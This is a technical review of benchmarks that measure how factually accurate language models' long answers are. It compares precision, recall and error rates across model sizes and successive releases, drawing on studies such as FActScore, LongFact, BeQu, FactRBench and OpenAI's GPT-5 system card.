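This formula predicts nine of the ten scores to within two points. The exception is Vicuna 7B, which scored 3.3 points higher than predicted. That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to detect a difference of one or two points. The original scores ran from 17 to 73, and nothing supports the formula outside that range. For example, it converts a perfect score of 100 to 68, which nobody has tested. The shared set therefore needs answers from accurate recent models too.

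Publishing separate counts of contradicted and undecided claims lets other researchers choose whether to treat undecided claims as errors when they calculate an error rate. Saving the evidence the verifier retrieved would also help, because web pages and search results change.

### Which published series can be linked

Lage and Ostermann come closest to properly linking two verifiers. They scored stored answers from all ten models with the new software, and the old scores were available for comparison. But the models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't extend the series to newer models. The comparison also includes only scores, not the claim counts behind them.

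BeQu has the best series of newer models. It covers nine GPT models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, and uses the same prompt and subjects for each. When Giordano and Razniewski changed the judge, they rescored the older models' answers. They have released the answers and the judged claims. But the series does not extend back to the human scores of 2023. The researchers collected all the answers in 2026, as lists of facts instead of prose biographies.

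Other results can be compared only within a single test. Bang and colleagues scored 13 models under the same conditions on LongWiki, but its questions change with every run. OpenAI usually tests a new model alongside older ones, though it has changed its test sets between releases.

No published series of scores seems to connect the human-checked biographies of 2023 with the models of 2025 and 2026. Min and colleagues released their biographies and labels, so a researcher could build one by having current models write about the same 183 people, with and without web search, and scoring the old and new biographies with one verifier. Annotators would then need to check a sample of the new biographies by the 2023 rules to find out whether the verifier is equally accurate on both sets.

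## Larger and smaller models under the same test

In tests that give every model the same prompts and the same verifier, larger models usually state more supported facts than smaller ones from the same family. Their precision is usually higher too, but this pattern is less reliable.

### Early comparisons

In 2023 Min and colleagues ran their automatic estimator on 13 sets of up to 500 biographies, 12 by language models and one by people. All the models scored well below the human writers. Two model families, Alpaca and Vicuna, came in more than one size. Both are versions of Meta's LLaMA, with Alpaca trained further on data made with InstructGPT and Vicuna on ChatGPT's answers. Precision rose with size in both, from 7 billion parameters (7B) to 13B to 65B for Alpaca and from 7B to 13B for Vicuna.

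The Alpaca result is easier to interpret than the Vicuna result because all three Alpaca sizes answered every prompt and wrote about 17 facts per biography. The larger Alpaca models must therefore have stated more supported facts and fewer unsupported ones. Vicuna 13B answered 77% of the prompts, compared with 91% for Vicuna 7B, so some of its higher precision may come from abstaining on obscure people.

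Models of the same size also differed widely. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both scored about 40%, MPT-Chat 7B scored 30% and StableLM 7B scored 17%. Min and colleagues suggest that the base model, the data and the training recipe could all have contributed.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues compared Gemini, GPT, Claude and PaLM-2 models on LongFact, with SAFE as the verifier. Larger models generally did better, according to a summary by Bang and colleagues. But Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, had the highest precision, at 92.8%. Its F1@64 was only 73.5%. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64 (95.0%) and F1@178 (66.4%).

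These published scores are averages over many answers, so they allow only a rough estimate of how much each model wrote. With a precision of 0.928, Haiku needs a recall of about 0.61 to reach an F1@64 of 0.735, or about 39 supported claims and 3 unsupported ones per answer. If GPT-4 Turbo's answers usually contained at least 64 supported claims, its F1@64 implies a precision of about 90%, and its F1@178 then implies about 93 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones. GPT-4 Turbo therefore probably made about three times as many errors per answer as Haiku, while stating more than twice as many correct facts.

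### Size steps within open families

Liu and colleagues built FactRBench, a set of 1,096 questions for measuring precision and recall, and used VeriFact to check the answers. The set contains 649 prompts from real chatbot conversations and 447 questions from moderated Reddit forums such as r/askscience. The table shows their results, in percent, for three open model families at three sizes each. The last two columns split recall by the source of the question.

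| Model | Precision | Recall | Recall, chatbot prompts | Recall, Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74.9 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 12.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 80.3 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 17.5 |
| Mistral 123B | 82.2 | 46.6 | 67.3 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0 | 37.3 | 54.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.9 | 40.2 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.5 | 46.1 | 68.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5 8B | 75.1 | 40.3 | 58.7 | 13.5 |
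| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.8 | 44.1 | 62.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 82.1 | 44.6 | 64.1 | 16.3 |

Overall recall rose with each step up in model size, and so did precision, except at the last step for Qwen. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models give more accurate and more comprehensive answers. Precision rose by 5 to 9 points between the smallest and middle models, but by at most 4.6 points after that.

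On the Reddit questions, where the reference facts come from popular human answers, recall fell slightly from the middle to the largest model in all three families. The drops are all under one point and could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the largest models covered more of what people had written.

For the chatbot prompts, the reference facts are the supported claims from answers by four large models, including Llama 3.1 405B. That model was therefore partly compared with its own answers, and Liu and colleagues warn that its recall may be inflated. This could explain much of its ten-point lead over Llama 3.1 70B on these prompts. Other large models may also benefit if they tend to mention the same facts as those four.

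The choice of evidence could also favour some models. Liu and colleagues checked every model against the same stored web pages, which they collected while checking the reference answers. If a model makes a true claim that appears in none of the reference answers, the stored pages may lack evidence for it, which would lower the model's precision.

Bang and colleagues tested more model sizes on LongWiki. They also gave the same models short questions drawn from Wikipedia that can be answered in a word or phrase. The last column below shows the share of these questions each model answered correctly, counting refusals as wrong. All figures are percentages.

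| Size step | Precision, long answers | Recall at K = 32, long answers | Correct, short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 45.4 to 53.7 | 64.0 to 66.3 | 8.7 to 30.1 |
| Gemma 2, 9B to 27B | 48.6 to 51.6 | 60.0 to 67.4 | 18.5 to 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 14B | 44.5 to 52.8 | 70.9 to 74.1 | 12.7 to 18.4 |
| Mistral, 7B to Nemo (12B) | 39.5 to 38.1 | 58.0 to 66.9 | 17.3 to 24.2 |
| Claude 3, Haiku to Sonnet | 65.2 to 57.0 | 59.0 to 65.0 | 17.7 to 19.0 |

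Recall rose at all five steps up in model size, but precision fell for Mistral and Claude. Bang and colleagues write that bigger models in a family have higher precision and F1 scores, but their own table shows otherwise for these two families. Mistral's drop of 1.4 points could be due to chance, but Claude's drop of eight points is too large for that. It cancelled Claude's gain in recall, so both Claude models have an F1@32 of 58.5%.

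The larger Mistral model answered considerably more short questions correctly, so it had evidently learned more facts. Its long answers contained more supported claims but also more unsupported ones. A larger model therefore isn't necessarily more precise, even if it has learned more facts.

### Size in BeQu

Giordano and Razniewski ran the main BeQu experiments on 20 models in September and October 2026. Models in BeQu answer with triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, birthPlace, Warsaw), instead of prose. The prompt gives 50 to 100 facts or more as a possible count for a very popular subject and only 5 or 10 for a less popular one.

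The benchmark's subjects are random Wikipedia titles with at least ten Wikidata statements and an article of at least 2,000 characters. A language model screened out ambiguous or uninformative ones. For the main ranking, every model listed facts about 500 subjects in each of five runs.

The researchers then sampled 1,000 of each model's triples per run to measure precision. To measure recall, they sampled 1,000 reference facts and asked the judge whether the model's full list for that subject implied each one. They drew a subject at random before drawing one of its facts, so subjects with long lists counted no more than those with short lists.

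This format needs no claim extraction, because the model has already split its answer into separate facts and named the subject of each. But triples can't easily express causes or conditions, and a model writing prose may make different mistakes from one filling in a list. BeQu's precision is therefore not an estimate of how accurate the same model's biographies would be.

The next table shows the results for three families, from the smallest model to the largest.

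| Model | Facts listed per subject | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7 | 0.213 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4 | 0.348 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7 | 0.374 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4.2 | 0.162 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15.8 | 0.311 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 0.402 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.6 | 0.093 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.4 | 0.203 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.7 | 0.224 |

F1 rose with each step up in model size, and the larger gain was always between the smallest and middle models. The larger Claude models had higher recall and about the same precision. GPT-5.4 had higher precision and recall than GPT-5 Mini, but GPT-5 Nano, which listed only about four facts per subject, had the highest precision of the three. Among the Gemma models, recall rose at both steps, and precision rose mainly between 12B and 27B. Gemma 3 27B listed far fewer facts than the 12B model but covered more of the reference facts.

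The Gemini models probably break the pattern. Google's Flash models are generally smaller than its Pro models, but Gemini 3 Flash had a higher F1 than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.452 against 0.390). Flash listed about 45 facts per subject, with 64.0% precision and 34.9% recall, while Pro listed about 13, with 88.7% precision and 25.0% recall. Flash's higher F1 therefore came from listing more facts, though with considerably lower precision.

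Across the ten open models, whose sizes are public, F1 has a correlation of 0.81 with the logarithm of the parameter count. A logarithmic scale is appropriate if each tenfold increase in size brings a similar gain. Size statistically accounts for about two thirds of the variation in F1 among these models (0.81² ≈ 0.66). With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.37 to 0.95. Giordano and Razniewski also report a correlation of 0.77 using rough guesses for the sizes of closed models, but this adds little evidence because the guesses could be far off.

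Llama 4 Scout is the clearest exception. It has 109B parameters but scored only 0.119, well below Gemma 3 12B, and the reference texts contradicted a quarter of its claims. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 17B of its parameters for each word or part of a word. That is still more than Gemma's 12B, so the number of active parameters doesn't explain the low score.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found a similar relationship between size and the ability to recall facts. Across 16 models with 1B to 405B parameters, the logarithm of size accounted for 79% of the variation in recall quality. These were dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. Adding mixture-of-experts models, measured by their total size, brought the number of models to 28 and lowered the figure to 71%.

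### The same facts in short and long answers

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found only modest gains from model size. They chose 600 Wikipedia subjects, half with many page views and half with few, and had a language model write five factual questions about each. They put the questions to 16 models both one at a time and combined into a single long query. A language model compared the answers with reference answers, and its verdicts agreed with a human annotator's for 92% of the short answers and 95% of the long ones.

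Most models got 30% to 50% of the facts right in either format, and nearly all did better on the short questions. Models were right in both formats or wrong in both for 73% to 78% of the facts. This share was similar for models of all sizes, so Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude that consistency does not improve with scale.

Models with similar consistency can differ greatly in knowledge. The researchers also took the share of facts a model got right in both formats and subtracted the share it got wrong in both. The results ranged from −0.51 to −0.01. If both of the models at these extremes were consistent on 75% of facts, the one at −0.51 got about 12% right in both formats and the one at −0.01 got 37%. The two 1B models from the Gemma and Llama families had very low accuracy, so they are probably near the lower end. The difference between the smallest models and the best ones is therefore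 larger than "modest" suggests.

Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. It was 57% after four correct answers in a row and 24% after three wrong ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as momentum, in which errors lead to further errors. But the subjects' popularity could explain some of this pattern, because a model that has just given four correct facts is more likely to be writing about a famous subject.

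The researchers also examined which components of four small Qwen models contributed to each answer. The sets of components overlapped somewhat more between formats for facts that a model got right in both than for those it got right in only one (0.316 compared with 0.272, where 1 means identical sets). Some errors in long answers may therefore come from difficulty retrieving a fact the model has learned.

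### Why the size of the gain varies

The range of model sizes tested could explain much of the disagreement. The study of short and long answers covered only 1B to 12B, slightly more than a tenfold increase. In FactRBench, precision rose by 5.9 points per tenfold increase in size for Mistral, 7.4 for Qwen and 7.9 for Llama, measured from the smallest to the largest model. Bang and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 give 6.8 points. At these rates, going from 1B to 12B would add only about 6 to 9 points.

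This estimate mixes two measures. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues scored accuracy on facts they asked for, so a model can't improve its score by leaving out facts it might get wrong. In FactRBench and LongWiki, the model chooses most of its claims, so a small model can have high precision if it makes only safe ones. A larger model may use its extra knowledge to add detail, which raises recall but can leave precision unchanged or lower it.

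The choice of subjects also affects the comparison between model sizes. Half of the subjects in the study of short and long answers have few page views, and small models probably get many of those wrong whether they have 4B or 12B parameters. Bang and colleagues, by contrast, left the most obscure Wikipedia pages out of LongWiki.

Errors may also build up differently in larger models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares models of different sizes within three open families, using 64 FActScore biography subjects and a verifier that searches the web. According to its subtitle, hallucinations "snowball faster in bigger language models". Larger models could still have higher overall precision if they make fewer errors to begin with, but their advantage could shrink as answers get longer.

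### What changes along with size

Developers often change the training data and methods along with a model's size. Of the three Mistral models in FactRBench, Mistral released the 7B model in 2023, the 123B model in July 2024 and the 24B model in March 2025. The 24B model was only two points less precise than the 123B model, and its newer training may have made up for some of the difference in size.

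BeQu's GPT comparison has the same problem, since GPT-5.4 came out after GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini. In BeQu's separate series of GPT releases, the full-size GPT-5 scored 0.165, about half of GPT-5 Mini's 0.311 in the main experiment. The Claude comparison also mixes versions 4.5 and 4.6. Of the three families, only Gemma allows a comparison of known sizes within one generation.

Differences between model families can be as large as those between sizes. In FactRBench, Llama 3.1 405B had a precision of 76.5%, barely above Qwen2.5 8B at 75.1% and Mistral 7B at 74.9%, although it has more than 50 times as many parameters. But in *Predictable Confabulations*, Llama models did better than expected for their size, while Qwen models did worse. The two studies use different measures, so Llama's training may have given it good recall of facts without making it as good at choosing what to include in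 a long answer.

Training also affects how often models decline to answer. On LongWiki, Llama 3.1 refused 22.7% of prompts at 8B, 13.5% at 70B and 8.9% at 405B. The larger models answered some prompts that the smallest one refused, so it is harder to tell how much of the difference in their scores comes from knowledge.

To isolate the effect of size, a developer would need to train several models on the same data with the same methods, then compare them on prompts they all answer. The Alpaca models of 2023 come fairly close to meeting these conditions. They were trained the same way, at least in the final stage, and they answered every prompt with biographies of nearly equal length.

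## Successive models under the same test

When researchers test old and new models with the same procedure, the newer models' answers usually contain more correct facts. The share of statements that are unsupported changes much less, so a newer model's answers often contain more unsupported statements in total. A few releases give answers with fewer statements than the model before them. The longest independent series of comparisons covers OpenAI's GPT models, and shorter ones exist for Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Grok.

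### Nine GPT releases in BeQu

Giordano and Razniewski asked nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, to list what they knew about the same 200 subjects. F1 rose from 0.135 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.443 for GPT-5.5, with dips at GPT-5 (0.165) and GPT-5.2 (0.234). Precision stayed between about 75% and 88%, so most of the change in F1 came from recall.

The F1 scores pin down recall quite closely, even for a model whose precision could be anywhere in that range. Rearranging the F1 formula gives:

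R = F1 × P ÷ (2P − F1)

GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall works out to 7.4% if its precision was 75% and 7.3% if it was 88%. For GPT-5.5, the two values are 31% and 30%. GPT-5.5 covered about four times as many of the reference facts as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Recall also gives a rough count of supported facts. In the main BeQu experiment, GPT-5.4 listed about 20 facts per subject, about 17 of them supported, and had a recall of 26.4%. The table assumes that the number of supported facts rises in proportion to recall.

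| Model | F1 | Recall | Supported facts per subject | Unsupported facts per subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.135 | about 7% | about 5 | 1 to 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.165 | about 9% | about 6 | 1 to 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.234 | 13.5% | about 9 | about 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.443 | about 30% | about 20 | 3 to 7 |

GPT-5.5 made more supported and more unsupported statements than GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the two models had the same precision, GPT-5.5 made about four times as many unsupported statements. Even if GPT-3.5 Turbo was at the bottom of the precision range and GPT-5.5 at the top, GPT-5.5 made about 1.6 times as many. In this series, newer models mainly made more true statements and did not make fewer errors per subject.

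### Why a cautious release looks more precise

GPT-5.2 had a precision of 87.7%, near the top of the range, and a recall of only 13.5%. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4's precision was about three points lower, but its recall was almost twice as high. GPT-5.4 listed roughly eight more supported facts per subject than GPT-5.2 and two more unsupported ones, which looks like a small step backwards if judged by precision alone.

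A model can gain precision by stopping earlier. Suppose it could state ten facts about a person with a 95% chance of being right on each, and ten more with a 75% chance. If it lists only the first ten, it makes 9.5 true statements and 0.5 false ones on average, for a precision of 95%. If it lists all twenty, it averages 17 true statements and 3 false ones, and precision falls to 85%. Training the model to stop after the first ten would therefore raise its precision by ten points without teaching it any new facts.

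A model can also skip whole subjects by returning empty lists. In the main experiment, GPT-5 Mini returned facts about at most 316 of the 500 subjects, compared with 450 for GPT-5.4. When GPT-5 Mini answered, it listed about 25 facts per subject, slightly more than GPT-5.4's 22. GPT-5 Mini's lower average number of facts across all subjects therefore came from empty lists, not shorter answers.

GPT-5's low score may have the same cause. If it covered as much as GPT-5.4 on each subject it answered, a recall of 9% would mean it left about two thirds of its lists empty. Counting the empty lists in the released answers would test this.

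Models changed in a similar way on short questions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) counts wrong answers and refusals separately on questions about very obscure facts. Of the questions they did not answer correctly, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini gave wrong answers to 98% to 99%, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano gave wrong answers to only 3% to 4% and refused the rest.

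*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* attributes part of the apparent loss of knowledge in newer models to this caution, and argues that they probably know facts they refuse to state. Claude 4.5 and 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 regained some of what earlier releases had lost, which fits that explanation. But a refusal looks the same whether or not the model knows the answer, so only a test that pushes models to guess could distinguish the two cases. Model size also matters. GPT-4o mini scored 55.4%, below the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's 62.2%, perhaps because it is a smaller model.

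Giordano and Razniewski also asked three models about ten subjects that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 listed no facts about any of them. DeepSeek V3.2 listed 131 facts about four of them, and Llama 4 Scout listed 32 about seven. GPT-5.4 also listed about twice as many supported facts about real subjects as GPT-5.2 did. A model can evidently say more about real subjects without inventing facts about fictitious ones, although ten subjects is a very small test.

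### Limits of the GPT series

The series counts only the supported facts a model lists as triples, and the model may be able to state many more. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's prose biographies contained about 20 supported facts each, roughly as many as the estimate for GPT-5.5 here. The subjects and the way of counting facts were different, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Still, GPT-3.5 Turbo could probably have stated more than its estimated five supported facts per subject. Part of the rise since then may come from newer models more closely following the instruction to list everything.

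The models ran at their default reasoning settings, which control how much a model works through a task before it answers. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 listed 21 facts per subject at low and medium effort and 23 at high, while Claude Opus 4.6 listed 11 at low, 19 at medium and 23 at high. A new default could therefore double the length of lists from a model like Opus with no change in its knowledge. GPT-5.4's lists changed little, so this is a less likely explanation for the GPT results, though earlier GPT models may have been more sensitive to the setting.

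The size of each dip is uncertain because the test covers only 200 subjects. Two experiments with Kimi K2.5 and the same prompt gave F1 scores 0.09 apart, more than the 0.07 gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The overall rise of 0.31 is too large to be explained by this kind of variation.

Undecided verdicts count as unsupported, which probably exaggerates the growth in errors. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 listed roughly three unsupported facts per subject, but the reference texts contradicted only about 1.3 of them. The rest were undecided, and some were probably true. A model that adds more obscure details is likely to get more undecided verdicts, so GPT-5.5's three to seven unsupported facts may include several correct ones.

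### LongFact with older and newer models

Ning and colleagues gave nine models the same 250 LongFact prompts and checked the answers with their MAD-Fact system. They measured recall against facts collected from answers by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus. They gave each fact a weight of 4 if all three models mentioned it, 3 if two did, and 2 if only one did. They also weighted precision. The table shows six of the nine models.

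| Model | Released | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 90.8% | 24.9% | 0.377 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | 87.7% | 44.5% | 0.569 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 84.7% | 42.0% | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 83.8% | 41.4% | 0.529 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 87.4% | 28.1% | 0.405 |
| QwQ-32B | 2025 | 76.3% | 41.6% | 0.516 |

GPT-4 Turbo came first, as it had in the original LongFact study, although several other models were more than a year newer. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro was a close second with an F1 of 0.552. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked last by F1 because it had the lowest recall of the nine models, despite having the highest precision.

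GPT-4 Turbo's answers contained more true statements than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but also more false ones. For every 100 points of weight in the reference facts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers contained about 25 points of supported claims and 2.5 of unsupported ones. GPT-4 Turbo's contained about 44 and 6, or about 1.8 times as much supported content and 2.5 times as much unsupported content.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and the company's older Qwen2.5 72B each supplied about 42 points of supported material, but QwQ supplied 13 points of unsupported material, compared with 8 for Qwen2.5. This difference may be due to QwQ's smaller size rather than its newer training, since it has less than half as many parameters.

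Ning and colleagues conclude that larger and more recent models are generally more factual, but their results support this only loosely. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came eighth because of its low recall. Even that example is uncertain, because the paper's list of tested models has the older Claude 3 Sonnet instead. The recall measure may also favour GPT-4 Turbo, since the closely related GPT-4o was one of the three models that supplied the reference facts.

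The precision figures are too close together to rank most of the models. The version of MAD-Fact in this experiment ran on GPT-4o mini, and in tests on claims with human labels it had rejected 14% to 23% of the correct ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's measured error rate on LongFact was 9.2%, so MAD-Fact must have rejected a smaller share of correct claims there, but the exact share is unknown. Verifier errors could account for a three-point gap in precision between the two OpenAI models, but a 20-point gap in recall is much harder to explain that way.

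### Claude, Gemini and other families

Among open models, the change from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 at 70 billion parameters resembled the GPT results, with recall rising nine points and precision falling about one. For closed models, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measured completeness and error separately on about 1,500 questions about images. For each question, people listed the relevant facts and marked the essential ones. A judge model then checked whether an answer covered the essential facts and whether it contained any contradiction.

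An answer can pass one check and fail the other. One response about a mural by the artist Kay Rosen included all four essential facts but failed the second check because it said her signature was on the mural in white, when her name is in black below it. The table shows the share of answers that passed each check for successive releases.

| Older and newer model | Covered the essential facts | Contained no contradiction |
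|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | 57.3% to 59.9% | 62.2% to 64.7% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 59.9% to 58.3% | 64.7% to 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 67.7% to 68.4% | 58.8% to 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 54.6% to 62.1% | 49.2% to 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 50.2% to 56.0% | 46.2% to 42.6% |

The clearest gains are in coverage, for the two Claude pairs. No newer model improved by more than 2.5 points on contradictions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Sonnet 4. The leaderboard lists Sonnet 4.5 as a "Thinking" model but not Sonnet 4, so the difference between them may reflect reasoning as well as the new release. Most of the GPT and Gemini changes are small enough to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for overall accuracy on this test are about three to four points either way.

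The judge's errors also make any real improvement look smaller. Compared with human labels, it flagged a contradiction in about 18% of the cases that had none and missed 22% of those that had one. At these error rates, a measured difference is about 60% of the true one, so GPT-5's 2.5-point gain over GPT-4.1 might really be about four points. That is still small compared with the fourfold rise in BeQu recall between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.5, though the image test covers a much shorter period.

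The rest of the suite tests single-fact questions answered from memory, questions answered with a search tool, and answers based on supplied documents. GPT-5.1 scored below GPT-5 on all three, by 13, 15 and 20 points. Lost knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since scores also fell on tasks where the model can look things up. A lower default reasoning setting is another possible cause. Gemini 3 Pro gained 13 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions from memory and 20 on search, but lost five on supplied documents. Cheng and colleagues work mostly at Google, whose models took the first two places overall. The GPT-5 models had the fewest contradictions on the image questions.

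Some successors leave out more facts and also make more errors. *HelpBench* (2026) checks open-ended advice on privacy, safety and security for facts that experts wanted included and misconceptions they wanted avoided. Grok 4 included 89% of the desired facts, while its successor, Grok 4.20, included 79%. Grok 4.20 also repeated more of the misconceptions (13%), so greater caution cannot explain the decline. On the same questions, Qwen 3 included 83% of the desired facts and Qwen 3.6 Plus included 88%, while GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu, barely changed between versions 4.6 and 5.1.

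Error rates fell sharply between some releases. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and asked for a citation with each factual claim. It counted claims as hallucinated if the cited source did not exist or did not support them. GPT-5.2 had a substantially lower rate than GPT-5, which is consistent with its high precision in BeQu. Stronger reasoning also led to longer answers with more claims, so a lower rate may not mean fewer errors per answer. Even the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a rate of about 30%.

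Academic references offer a narrower test, because a cited paper either exists or does not. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the share of fabricated references fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o mini to 11.4% with GPT-5 mini, the lowest in the ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5, also a newer small model, had the highest share.

The choice of papers may explain part of this contrast. The median cited paper had 743 citations for GPT-4o mini and 1,036 for GPT-5 mini, while the median fell from 743 for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 362 for Haiku 4.5. Well-known papers are easier to recall correctly, so GPT-5 mini may have reduced its error rate partly by citing better-known papers, while Haiku 4.5 cited more obscure ones.

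## What companies report about their own models

Developers usually test a new model against its predecessor before release, often on user conversations that outside researchers cannot see. OpenAI has published detailed results for long answers. The system card for GPT-5, a safety report released with the model in August 2025, describes two tests, one using public prompts that ask for long factual answers and the other using prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations. Errors fell sharply on both, though the size of the drop depends on which older model is the baseline. OpenAI has since changed the prompts and the measures several times. Its main measure, which it calls the "hallucination rate", counts factual errors.

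### How o3 graded the GPT-5 models

For the public test, OpenAI took biography prompts from FActScore and prompts from the two parts of LongFact, one about broad concepts and one about specific objects such as people and places. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 checked the answers in two steps. It first listed the relevant factual claims, each as a sentence that makes sense on its own, and left out repeats and anything fictional. In the example OpenAI gave the model, two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims.

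Separate copies of o3 then checked the claims in groups of 10, with access to the prompt and the full answer. Each copy could search the web up to three times per claim and had to mark the claim as true, false or unsure. It was not to count an error if the evidence contradicted the extracted claim but not the original answer, which should prevent some false alarms from claims distorted during extraction.

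OpenAI does not explain how it counts "unsure" verdicts, but it probably doesn't treat them as errors. Some models had error rates below 1%, so if "unsure" verdicts were included, o3 must have marked fewer than one in a hundred of those models' claims "unsure". Other verifiers leave far more claims undecided. The results are therefore closest to the contradicted share in other studies, not to the whole unsupported share.

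OpenAI ran the test with and without letting the model that writes the answers browse the web. In the runs without browsing, o3 had to ignore statements about what information exists online. A model could therefore write that it found nothing reliable about a person, and this would not count against it even if plenty of information existed.

The table combines two charts from the card, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. Each cell gives the percentage of wrong claims with browsing on, then off. The model gpt-5-thinking reasons before it answers and succeeds o3, while the faster gpt-5-main succeeds GPT-4o. The mini and nano models are smaller versions of gpt-5-thinking, and the mini version succeeds o4-mini.

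| Model | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.7 / 1.1 | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 3.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 1.8 | 1.0 / 3.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 / 0.9 | 1.9 / 3.1 | 2.1 / 7.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 / 5.9 | 5.1 / 7.9 | 5.7 / 24.2 |
| o4-mini | 3.1 / 2.3 | 4.1 / 9.6 | 5.1 / 37.7 |
| gpt-5-main | – / 0.8 | – / 1.3 | – / 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | – / 0.9 | – / 1.1 | – / 5.6 |

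### An improvement that depends on the baseline

o3's error rate was more than five times that of gpt-5-thinking on all three sets of prompts, with and without browsing. If o3 graded its own answers more leniently, the true gap is larger. But o3 was a weak baseline. Without browsing, 24.2% of its claims in biographies were wrong, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4o, which is almost a year older. GPT-4o also had slightly lower error rates than gpt-5-thinking on both parts of LongFact. Much of GPT-5's improvement over o3 therefore reversed an earlier decline. On objects and biographies, gpt-5-main did slightly worse than GPT-4o, the model it replaced.

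OpenAI found that o3 answered 54% of SimpleQA's short questions correctly and GPT-4o 44%, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain o3's high error rate. One possible explanation is that o3 filled its biographies with more details it was unsure about. The charts cannot confirm this because they do not give the number of claims per answer.

Results for the smaller models are better evidence that caution reduces errors. Without browsing, the error rate on biographies fell from 37.7% for o4-mini to 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. On SimpleQA, the newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini and abstained on about half of the questions. Because it showed no sign of knowing more, its lower error rate on biographies suggests that it left out many details it didn't know, or declined to write some biographies. OpenAI gives no abstention rate for the biographies, so it is unclear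 how much information a typical one still contains.

Browsing helped most with biographies, where it cut the error rate by about three quarters for both o3 and gpt-5-thinking. It made less difference on broad concepts, which models probably already know more about. On those, o4-mini's error rate was higher with browsing (3.1%) than without it (2.3%). Searching may have led o4-mini to add incorrect details, but OpenAI does not report how many prompts it used, so chance could also explain a gap this small.

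The lowest measured error rates limit how many correct claims o3 could have rejected. gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate on concepts was 0.6%, so o3 can have rejected at most about 0.6% of the correct claims in those answers. That is far below the false-alarm rates of the academic verifiers, many of which count undecided claims as unsupported. But a low measured rate does not limit how many false claims o3 could have accepted.

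### Wrong claims per ChatGPT answer

The second test uses prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A different language model with web access grades the answers and separates major errors from minor ones. OpenAI's chart of the results, which is for answers with browsing on, gives the number of correct claims per answer and the share of claims that are wrong. If e is that share, the number of wrong claims follows:

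wrong claims per answer = correct claims per answer × e ÷ (1 − e)

For GPT-4o this gives 6.8 × 0.129 ÷ 0.871, or about 1.0. The table applies the formula to all four models.

| | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims per answer | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| Share of claims that are wrong | 12.9% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Wrong claims per answer (calculated) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
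| Answers with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 4.8% |

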